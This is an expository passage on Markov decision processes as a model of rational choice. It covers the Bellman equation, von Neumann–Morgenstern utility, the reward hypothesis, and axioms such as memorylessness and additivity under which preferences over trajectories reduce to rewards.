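# Markov decision processes as a model of rational choice: what they assume about preferences over trajectories

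## Sequential decisions, trajectories and expected utility

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world it only partly controls. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action. The next state depends on the action and on chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. It aims to make its total reward as large as possible on average. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as scheduling machine maintenance. Economists and ecologists use it too, and it is now the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

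A Markov decision process (MDP) makes assumptions about preferences. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards ranks whole trajectories against each other, and a person might hold rankings that no such sum can represent. Expected utility theory starts from an agent's rankings of gambles and derives numbers from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its best-known theorem in 1944. In both theories the agent maximises the average of some number, but an MDP makes further assumptions about preferences by requiring that number to be a sum of rewards.

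### States, trajectories and rewards

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the mathematician Richard Bellman described a general class of systems whose condition at any time is given by a set of quantities, the state variables, and which require decisions at certain times. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applied this to a factory machine that wears out. At each stage the machine may produce a perfect item, produce a defective one, or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. The operator can inspect a possible source of failure, replace a part, or keep producing, and wants to minimize the expected cost per item. The state is a short list that records, for each source of failure, how many items the machine has made since someone last examined that source. Given that list, nothing else about the machine's past affects what happens next.

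This is the Markov property, named after Andrey Markov. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* compare it to mechanics, where the position and momentum of a rigid body, plus the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion without its history. Sutton and Barto (2018) add, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, that the property is best seen as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. If the past still affects the future once the state is known, the state's description is incomplete.

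*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls a Markov decision process without its costs a controlled Markov process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It doesn't include goals, so two agents with opposite aims could face the same controlled Markov process.

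A trajectory is one complete course of events in such a process, written as a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …. Sutton and Barto also include the rewards in the sequence, but it is better to leave them out here because the dispute is about whether rewards can score a trajectory properly. The history is the part of the trajectory that has already happened when the agent must choose. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may depend on the whole history, and either kind may be randomised.

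Once the agent has a policy, every trajectory has a definite probability. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as letting the dynamics run by drawing a starting state, then repeatedly drawing an action from the policy and the next state from the transition probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the probability of the trajectory. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a gamble whose prizes are trajectories, which is what makes it possible to apply expected utility theory to sequential decisions.

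To turn a controlled Markov process into an MDP, add a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a rule for adding rewards up. The reward is a Markov reward: it depends on the latest transition and on nothing earlier. The total along a trajectory is the return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0 the agent cares about the next reward only; as γ approaches 1 it becomes more farsighted. Discounting also has a purely technical job. In a process that never ends, an undiscounted reward of 1 per step adds up to infinity, and then one cannot say which of two such policies is better. With γ below 1 the same stream adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Where every trajectory stops after finitely many steps, γ can simply be 1.

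A reward applies to a single step, while a return applies to a whole trajectory. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. It depends on the policy the agent follows, and from here on v means the value under the best policy.

### The Bellman equation

Returns have a convenient property. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Average over what chance might do, let the agent pick its best action, and the same relation holds between the values of states:

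v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation (strictly, the Bellman optimality equation). In words: a state is worth what its best action is worth, and an action is worth the reward it brings on average plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Bellman's 1957 recurrence for the machine has the same shape, with costs in place of rewards and a count of items still to produce in place of a discount. The least expected cost of making N items is the cost of the best decision now, plus the expected least cost of making N − 1 items from the state that results.

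A very small environment, the two-choice example, illustrates the equation. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R), reaches the same middle state either way, and chooses left or right again before the process ends. The four possible trajectories are LL, LR, RL and RR. Choosing L earns a reward of 1 at the first choice and 2 at the second, choosing R always earns 0, and there is no discounting.

The way to solve it is backward induction, which means beginning at the last decision. In the middle state, L earns 2 and R earns 0, and nothing follows, so the agent should go left and the middle state has value 2. Now step back to the start. Going left earns 1 and leads to a state worth 2, for a total of 3. Going right earns 0 and leads to the same state, for a total of 2. So the agent goes left, the start has value 3, and the best trajectory is LL. The returns of all four are:

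| Trajectory | First reward | Second reward | Return | Return with discount factor γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2γ |
| RL | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2γ |
| LR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting doesn't change the best policy in this example, but it can change the ranking below it. The agent prefers RL to LR when γ is above one half, and LR to RL when γ is below. So even in a case this small, the choice of discount factor is a substantive assumption about the agent's preferences.

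The calculation at the middle state did not depend on how the agent got there. The agent has four deterministic Markov policies, one for each pair of choices, but eight deterministic history-dependent ones, since the second choice may depend on the first. The extra four include the rule "repeat the first choice". With these rewards, the extra policies offer no advantage, because a second L adds 2 whatever the first choice was.

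This holds beyond the example. Grand-Clément proves that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as every history-dependent policy from every starting state. If an agent in state s takes one more action and then receives the value v of the state it reaches, its expected discounted return is at most the maximum on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. That maximum is v(s), whatever history led to s. Repeating the argument for each later step extends the bound to the whole future. The proof requires both parts of the Markov assumption, that past events affect neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards.

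When a process never ends there is no last decision to begin from, but the Bellman equation still pins down the values. One of Grand-Clément's examples is a loop. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action has these chances reversed. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays 0, and both lead back to the start. Put p at 0.8 and γ at 0.9. The good state is always worth exactly 1 more than the bad one, so the agent should take the first action, and the equations become

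v(good) = 1 + 0.9 v(start)

v(bad) = 0.9 v(start)

v(start) = 0.9 · ( 0.8 v(good) + 0.2 v(bad) )

Substituting the first two into the third gives v(start) = 0.72 + 0.81 v(start), so v(start) is about 3.79. In larger problems, one can start with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation to the latest guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution.

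Once the agent has the values, it can plan simply by looking one step ahead and taking the action that scores best, because v already accounts for everything later. Getting the values is the hard part. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, as Sutton and Barto note, so learning programs have to approximate the values. A large part of the model's appeal is that it reduces a long-range problem to a series of one-step problems, which depends on the goal being a sum of this particular kind.

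### Preferences over gambles

Nothing so far explains why an agent should maximise the *average* of anything. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome may itself be a lottery, and multiplying the probabilities through then gives a single lottery over final outcomes.

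*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) illustrates the theorem with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and one in Rome to one in a remote village. The same example can illustrate the four axioms, in which L, M and N stand for any lotteries and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered Rome for certain or a coin toss between Paris and the village, the traveller has to be able to rank them. "They can't be compared" is not an allowed answer.
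2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Someone who puts Paris above Rome and Rome above the village must put Paris above the village.
3. Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions (with N's share below 100%). Suppose there is a 30% chance that a strike keeps the traveller at home whatever they have booked. If they would book Paris over Rome with no strike in prospect, they should still book Paris.
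4. Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some probability p makes the agent indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. However dull the village, some chance of Paris is high enough to make the gamble exactly as good as Rome.

The expected utility result depends mostly on the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed a coin to decide whether the agent gets the common prize N or its choice of L or M, but has not yet shown the result. If the coin came up for N, the choice between L and M makes no difference, and if it didn't, the agent is better off having chosen the one it prefers. Critics reject independence more often than the other axioms, and completeness is an admitted idealisation.

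The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is Σ p(x) u(x), the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Li wrote the proof for finitely many outcomes in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because the theorem is proven, anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject an axiom.

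The proof constructs the utilities, which shows what they mean. We give the best outcome, Paris, a utility of 1 and the worst, the village, a utility of 0. To find Rome's utility, we offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble that gives Paris with probability p and the village otherwise. At p = 0.99 they take the gamble, and at p = 0.1 they take Rome. By continuity they are indifferent at some p in between, and the other axioms guarantee that there is only one such p. Rome's utility is that value of p, say 0.7.

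Suppose a lottery gives Rome or the village with equal chances. By independence, the traveller won't mind replacing Rome with the gamble they consider just as good, 70% Paris and 30% village. The lottery then gives a 35% chance of Paris and a 65% chance of the village. Its expected utility, half of 0.7 plus half of 0, is also 0.35. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some probability of the best outcome. That probability is the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller prefers a higher one. Taking the average follows from the substitution, so it isn't an extra assumption about how to treat risk.

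The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives Paris 5, Rome 3.8 and the village 1, and these numbers rank every lottery as the old ones did. (Li's text prints 3.5 for Rome, an arithmetic slip.) The traveller's indifference puts Rome seven tenths of the way from the village to Paris on any scale, so fixing two of the numbers determines the rest. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, so it makes no sense to call 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C, but both scales agree on which of two temperature gaps is larger. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that Paris has five times the utility of the village, but the step from the village to Rome is bigger than the step from Rome to Paris on every scale, and this reflects which gambles the traveller would accept.

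Rewards can be rescaled and shifted almost as freely as utilities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in the two-choice example, where each trajectory has two steps and so gains the same amount, and in the infinite discounted processes that Grand-Clément treats. But it can change the best policy when trajectories differ in length, as in the maze that Sutton and Barto ask their readers to consider. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent escapes, the best policy is to get out as fast as possible. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is never to leave. The zero point of rewards can therefore matter when the agent can choose whether to take another step, even though the zero point of a trajectory's utility is arbitrary.

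### Trajectories as outcomes

The two theories also have different starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two readings of expected utility. One takes utilities as basic and uses them to determine what an agent should prefer, while the other takes preferences as basic and derives the utilities. The designer of an MDP normally follows the first approach, writing down a reward function that determines the preferences, whereas the VNM theorem follows the second. To compare them, one has to apply the theorem to the kind of outcome that an MDP produces.

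Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this by letting the outcomes be trajectories of finite length. The four axioms then apply to lotteries over trajectories, and the theorem supplies a trajectory utility function, one number for each complete course of events. The controlled Markov process plays hardly any part in this. As they point out, its only role is to determine which trajectories are possible; the actual transition probabilities don't matter. This makes the axioms rather demanding, since the agent must rank every lottery over possible trajectories, including lotteries that no policy could bring about. (The two-choice example happens to be free of this worry. By randomising, and by letting the second choice depend on the first, an agent there can produce any lottery over the four trajectories it likes. A Markov policy can't: an even chance of LL or RR, with no chance of the other two, requires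 remembering the first move.)

Suppose we question an agent in the two-choice example as we questioned the traveller. LL is its favourite and gets 1, and RR is its least favourite and gets 0. The agent is indifferent between RL for certain and a two-thirds chance of LL (with RR otherwise), and between LR for certain and a one-third chance of LL (again with RR otherwise). The utilities of LL, RL, LR and RR are therefore 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Multiplying them by 3, which the theorem permits, gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, the returns in the table. The rewards of 1 and 2 therefore accurately represent this agent's preferences.

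Those answers were convenient, but the VNM axioms would have allowed any others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show this with an environment of almost the same shape, in which two routes lead into a shared state and two lead out. An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still prefer one way out if it came in by the first route and the other if it came in by the second. In the two-choice example, such an agent would rank LL above LR but RR above RL. Its choice in the middle state depends on its past, even though the past has no bearing on what will happen next. Under the VNM axioms alone, each trajectory has its own utility, and the utilities of different trajectories need not be related.

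If the example is extended to twenty choices between two actions, and the next state is the same whichever action the agent takes, there are 1,048,576 trajectories, each with its own utility. If utility is a sum of step-by-step rewards, only 40 numbers are needed, one for each action at each step, and the Bellman equation then finds the best policy in twenty small comparisons. The four axioms don't guarantee such a sum, because none of them mentions steps or time. For utility to take this form, the agent's preferences over whole trajectories must also meet some further condition on how they relate to its preferences over their parts.

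## The case for rewards: why AI research adopted the model

The people who developed the MDP worked on problems in which costs were sums of money, so adding them up needed no justification. They did not start from a condition on preferences. AI researchers later adopted the model, mostly for practical reasons, and some came to believe that a sum of rewards can represent any goal.

### From equipment replacement to reinforcement learning

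In 1949 Bellman wanted to spend the summer at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank, and asked Ed Paxson what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. The story comes from excerpts of Bellman's autobiography chosen by Stuart Dreyfus. Bellman notes that the recurrence in the 1957 paper arose from a question about replacing equipment that Dreyfus had treated at RAND.

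Most of that paper is pure mathematics, and the example of a machine that wears out comes only at the end. Bellman proves that if every decision leaves some minimum chance of moving from any state to any other, the best total over N stages grows like N times a constant that is the same for every starting state. In the long run, then, the machine's operator can settle on one fixed policy for inspection and replacement.

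Ronald Howard, who later wrote an early book on the subject, worked on a catalogue-mailing policy for Sears, Roebuck, the American mail-order retailer. Howard (2002) recalls a model with about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward for a transition was the marginal profit from it, less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's addressing system, and a vacuum-tube computer found the best policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. That policy differed both from the one Sears had been using and from the one that would have earned most in the coming season, because it took account of how a mailing would affect later transitions. The model predicted a gain of a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and the results on the full set of customers closely matched the prediction.

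The slow computer runs led Howard to look for a more direct method, and after about six months he had policy iteration. The method starts with any policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964), he listed maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control as areas for a generalised version of the model. But in 1978 he could name only one other significant application, in metals futures, and he regretted that the subject now belonged mainly to mathematicians.

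Reinforcement learning grew out of a different tradition, the psychology of trial and error in animals. John Andreae's work in 1969 is the earliest use of MDPs in the field that Sutton and Barto know of, but the version that caught on was Chris Watkins's, in 1989. Watkins's method, Q-learning, turns the Bellman equation into a rule for learning from experience. The agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little way towards a target, which is the reward it got plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the state it reached. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 6, and γ is 0.9, the target is 6.4, and moving a tenth of the way there gives a new estimate of 5.14. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or remember how it got to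 the state, since in an MDP neither the reward nor the next state depends on that history.

*The communities of sequential decision problems*, a guide to the fields that study such problems, accordingly says that reinforcement learning began as a set of techniques for approximating Bellman's equation. The model was also more general than classical planning, in which a goal is a condition that a state either meets or fails to meet. Rewards can also express degrees of success, penalties along the way and the risk of failure. Sutton and Barto present the MDP as a proposal that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals between an agent and its environment: actions, states and rewards. They acknowledge that this may not represent every such problem usefully, and one of their exercises asks the reader to look for clear exceptions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement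 Learning* (2024) calls the MDP and its close variants the "straightforward answer" to the question of what the field's canonical model is.

### What rewards make easy

Reward functions are attractive mainly because they let the designer say what the agent should achieve without saying how. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Its charge is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when its charge is low it can also return to its base and recharge.

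Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one, that a search on high charge leaves the charge high 80% of the time, and that γ is 0.9. A robot that searches when the charge is high and recharges when it is low then has a value of about 16.9 in the high state and 15.3 in the low one. Searching on low charge would be better only if the battery had more than about an 86% chance of lasting through the search. A better battery may therefore change the best behaviour, but the reward function stays the same, and the designer never has to work out the 86% threshold.

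A list of instructions would not have carried over this way. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) quotes earlier researchers who defended rewards on these grounds, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of a task". The advantage disappears if the designer rewards means instead of ends. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them but still lose the game.

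Rewards are "succinct" in that ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 trajectories but need only 20 rewards. This reduction matters even more to an agent that has to learn the values by trial. If the rewards are fixed and the agent sees each one as it comes, it can learn all 20 in two runs, taking the first action every time in one run and the second every time in the other. If every trajectory could have any value, the agent would have to try all 1,024, because the first 1,023 would give it no information about the last.

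The reward model similarly reduces computation. If the choice in Howard's model had been only whether to mail a catalogue in each of 50 states, there would have been 2⁵⁰ deterministic Markov policies, about a million billion. One pass of the Bellman equation over the same model takes at most 5,000 multiplications (50 states, two actions, 50 possible next states), and the passes converge quickly unless γ is very close to 1. This works because some optimal policy needs only the current state, so the computer never has to consider policies that depend on the past.

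Rewards are also flexible enough to make any deterministic Markov policy optimal. Call the policy π, and let π(s) be the action it takes in state s. Then set

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the most any agent could get, so π is optimal. If γ is 0.9 and there is no final step, the agent's return is 10. Departing from π after t steps loses γᵗ, and later rewards cannot make up the loss. In the two-choice example, if π is "left first, then right", the return is 2 for LR, 1 for LL and RR, and 0 for RL.

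Such a reward is of limited use. Whoever writes it must already know the right action in every state, and it is no help in a new environment, so it lacks what made rewards attractive. The designer also controls only the top of the ranking, so LL and RR come out equal whether or not the designer thinks they are equally good. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection to defining goals by behaviour. They argue that if the goal is just a certain policy, intelligence is needed only to carry out that policy or rewrite it in another form. The construction also does not cover rules that depend on the past, such as "repeat the first choice".

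### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis makes a broader claim than the points above, which could all be true even if rewards suited only some problems. It holds that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Richard Sutton stated the hypothesis in 2004, though his textbook with Barto credits Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, with suggesting it.

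The VNM axioms support taking an expected value. Using a single number means that an agent with several aims must have some rate of exchange between them. Bowling and colleagues point out that the word "received" has two readings. Either the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, or someone outside, usually the designer, sends it. On the second reading, the goal belongs to the designer, and the agent need not have any preferences of its own.

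The hypothesis doesn't specify what the reward may depend on, which greatly affects how strong a claim it makes. If the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far, the designer can set it equal to the change in utility that the latest step caused, so that the rewards add up to the trajectory's utility. Bowling and colleagues note that the VNM axioms are then sufficient and the hypothesis becomes trivial. But an MDP needs a Markov reward, which requires the preferences to satisfy a further axiom.

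In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that the generic objective of maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to see, remember, plan and cope with other squirrels. On this view, abilities don't each need a goal of their own, such as picking out and recognising objects in the case of perception. Silver and colleagues add that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward could amount to a solution to artificial general intelligence.

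The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent will develop by pursuing one. One can accept either and reject the other. Someone might think that a squirrel's abilities come from maximising food, but that some human purposes have no faithful reward function. Someone else might grant that every purpose has one, but doubt that any agent would learn language by maximising it.

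People confuse the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards with the claim that reinforcement learning is enough to build AI, partly because Sutton helped put forward both. An argument also connects them. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton repeated in a 2021 discussion published by AIhub. If McCarthy's definition is right and the claim about goals is true, then, as Bowling and colleagues observe, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. But this conclusion depends on the claim about goals. Evidence that reinforcement learning produces capable systems doesn't show whether that claim is true, because a very capable system may still be maximising a poor stand-in for what its designer wanted.

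### Where the model fits

The more modest defence is that the model works for tasks with well-defined objectives. Chess is a good case for seeing what this involves.

The first requirement is an adequate state. According to Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a state can replace the history without loss exactly when the available actions, the cost of the next step and the probabilities of the next state depend on the history only through the state. A picture of a chessboard doesn't quite meet this condition, because some of the rules refer to earlier moves. Whether a player may castle depends on whether the king or the rook has already moved, and whether a pawn may capture en passant depends on the move just made. The rules on draws depend on how often each position has occurred and how long ago someone last captured a piece or moved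 a pawn. A chess program can discard the rest of the history once its state includes everything from the past that the rules refer to.

Chess has a fixed goal, known in advance, which makes the steps easy to score. Sutton and Barto give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The expected return is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Choosing these numbers still involves a judgement, because they make a certain draw as good as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament has different preferences, but the designer can accommodate them by changing only the reward for a draw.

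The model fits chess better than it fits an assistant that advises someone over several months about whether to change careers. Much of what matters (savings, health, what the person's family thinks) may never come up in the conversation, so the record of the conversation is not an adequate state. The person's goal may shift, partly because of the advice. It might take years to find out whether the advice was good, and by then people could reasonably disagree about it. Scoring the individual steps is even harder, because a blunt remark in March may have been useful only because of something the assistant said in February. A suitable reward function may still exist, but the designer can't take it directly from the rules, as with chess, and the case for rewards rested largely on their being easy to write down.

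Sutton and Barto write that solving the Bellman equation exactly relies on three assumptions that rarely hold in practice: the designer knows the transition probabilities, there is enough computing power, and the states have the Markov property. Learning from experience removes the need for the first, and approximation reduces the computing power required. But if the state leaves out something that matters, or the reward describes the wrong goal, more computing power or a better algorithm will only give a more accurate solution to the wrong problem.

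### The model in current use

Operations researchers still use MDPs. Büyüktahtakın calls the model powerful and computationally convenient, but finds it restrictive for problems with complicated constraints or whole-number decisions, for which the field has other methods.

AI developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its score for a finished answer serves as the reward. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the second model. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* begins with MDPs and later extends the same notation to rewards from preferences and from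 such checks. David Abel and Michael Herrmann (2025) covered both the reward hypothesis and human feedback in a lecture on reward at the University of Edinburgh.

The old arguments for rewards apply only in part here. In the set-up just described, the only reward comes at the end and depends on the whole answer, so it is a trajectory utility. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible answers of 100 tokens. The second model can score them because it generalises from the comparisons it has seen, not because utility is a sum over steps. The Markov condition also rules out very little within a single answer, because the state contains every earlier token and the final reward can depend on all of them. The condition matters again when preferences depend on something outside the text, such as an earlier conversation that the model can't see.

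The reward also does not account for everything such a model does. A comment under the 2025 post *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argued that the language models of the time got most of their behavioural tendencies from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, with a little reinforcement learning on top. The commenter contrasted them with the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning.

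Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report that reinforcement learning researchers still most often describe tasks as MDPs, and that the history of rewards has depended much more on what rewards make it possible to compute than on which goals they can express. Pitis (2019) wrote that researchers commonly assumed an MDP could represent complex preferences, including arbitrary human ones, but knew of no study, including that paper, that had directly justified the model from axioms as an account of rationality in general. Pitis found this unsurprising because people had historically applied the model to one task at a time, as Bellman did with equipment replacement. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh published axioms for Markov rewards in 2022.

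## The axioms that turn preferences over trajectories into rewards

An MDP scores a trajectory by adding up Markov rewards, but the VNM axioms don't guarantee that an agent's preferences can be represented this way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add successively stronger conditions to the axioms and prove what form the trajectory utility function takes under each. Bowling and colleagues reached a closely related result from a condition of their own. By these theorems, preferences have a reward of the corresponding form if and only if they meet the condition.

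Three different goals for the agent in the two-choice example show that some of the conditions can hold while others fail. Under the familiar points goal, a first L earns 1 and a second L earns 2. Under the balance goal, the agent starts with 1 unit in an account and wants the highest expected final balance. L leaves the balance unchanged, and R halves it. Under the repeat goal, a trajectory is worth 1 if the second choice repeats the first, and 0 otherwise.

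| | Points | Balance | Repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u(LL) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| u(LR) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u(RL) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u(RR) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gain from choosing L second, after L | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain from choosing L second, after R | 2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| u(LL) + u(RR) | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| u(LR) + u(RL) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the expected value of any of these columns satisfies all four VNM axioms.

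### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Write h·t for a history h with one more transition t at the end, and ε for the empty trajectory, in which nothing has happened yet. If the agent's preferences also cover unfinished trajectories, the VNM theorem gives each of those a utility too. The reward that makes the reward hypothesis trivial, the change in utility that the latest step causes, is then

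r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards up along a trajectory, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving u(trajectory) − u(ε). Setting u(ε) = 0, which the theorem permits, makes the return equal to the utility. This works for any VNM goal, including every goal in the table.

The reward this construction produces can depend on the whole history. In the repeat goal, if the unfinished trajectories L and R both have a utility of 0, the first choice earns 0. Choosing L in the middle state then earns 1 if the agent came by L and 0 if it came by R. The same transition has two rewards, so the reward isn't Markov. Bowling and colleagues point out that in general nobody can compute such a reward without remembering the entire history, which may be too much for any bounded agent or outside observer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction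 to split a complete sequence's score into scores for its steps, and each step's score again depends on everything up to that point.

There is still one number per history, so nothing has become simpler. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, says that a serious drawback of the classical theory is that it assumes enough computing power to maximise over an exponentially large set of trajectories.

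### Memorylessness

Let A and B be lotteries over trajectories that start from a state s, and let τ be any trajectory that ends in s. Write τ·A for τ followed by whatever A brings. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call preferences memoryless if

τ·A is at least as good as τ·B exactly when A is at least as good as B.

Past events may make the agent's life better or worse, but they never change how it ranks possible futures. The points and balance goals meet this condition because L is the better second choice whatever came first. The repeat goal does not, because the gain from choosing L second is 1 after L and −1 after R.

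With this axiom added to the VNM axioms, every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

for every trajectory τ that can follow t. The proof rests on a fact about VNM utilities that came up with the traveller: two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike differ only in their zero point and their unit. Take a transition t that leads to state s′. There are two ways to put a number on a lottery A that starts from s′. One is its own utility, u(A), and the other is the utility it has with t in front, u(t·A). By memorylessness both give the same ranking. So one must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other, u(t·A) = a + b·u(A), with b positive. If A is the empty trajectory, u(A) is 0 and a has to equal u(t). This is the reward, and b is the multiplier.

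The balance goal illustrates how the multiplier works. The theorem gives the empty trajectory a utility of 0, so we subtract the opening balance of 1 from every utility, which turns the column into 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. L then has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. R has a reward of −0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5, because halving the account also halves what any later choice can gain or lose. The utility of RR is then −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, which matches the column.

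Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a controlled Markov process with such rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP. It takes two numbers per transition where the VNM axioms alone required one per trajectory. A form of the Bellman equation survives as well, with m(t) in the place of γ. Suppose the agent has reached state s by some trajectory τ. Whatever it does next, its total utility will be u(τ) plus the product of the multipliers along τ times the utility of what follows. The history contributes a constant and a positive factor, and neither affects which future is best. So some Markov policy is optimal, provided that every policy has a well-defined value. (The proviso matters because multipliers may be larger than 1, in which case utilities along an endless trajectory can grow without limit.)

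This fits the more general account in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026), which derives the Bellman equation from three requirements: the history affects the next state only through some summary, returns can be broken up step by step, and the method of averaging over random outcomes respects both. Here the Markov property makes the current state an adequate summary for prediction, memorylessness lets returns be broken up step by step, and taking expected values respects both.

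For the repeat goal there is no such guarantee. When moves never fail, the Markov policy "always go left" earns the full utility of 1. But suppose the agent's first move takes it down the right-hand route by mistake one time in ten. Then "always go left" earns 0.9 on average, while an agent that remembers which route it took can repeat that move and earn 1.

Assuming that preferences are memoryless is plausible as a modelling convention, but the inference Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use to support it is weak. They argue that in a Markovian world the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But a state can contain everything needed for prediction and still leave out something the agent cares about. For example, I may care whether I promised yesterday to go left, even if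 the promise has no effect on where the two routes lead.

### Additivity

An MDP with plain sums has m(t) = 1 everywhere. Memorylessness doesn't imply this, so it allows behaviour that a sum of rewards can't produce. Suppose someone chooses between a long holiday, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, and a training course, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. They then take one of two jobs, with utilities of 1 and 0.9. Taken separately, the holiday is better than the course and the first job is better than the second. But the holiday followed by the better job has a utility of 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, while the course followed by the worse job has a utility of 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If utility were additive, combining the better option from each pair would always give the higher total.

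The axiom that closes the gap is harder to read than memorylessness. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state s, let A and B be lotteries that start from s, let C and D be any lotteries at all, and let p be any probability. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·A) + (1 − p)C is at least as good as p(τ₁·B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. If τ₂ is empty and C equals D, independence cancels the common part, and what remains is memorylessness.

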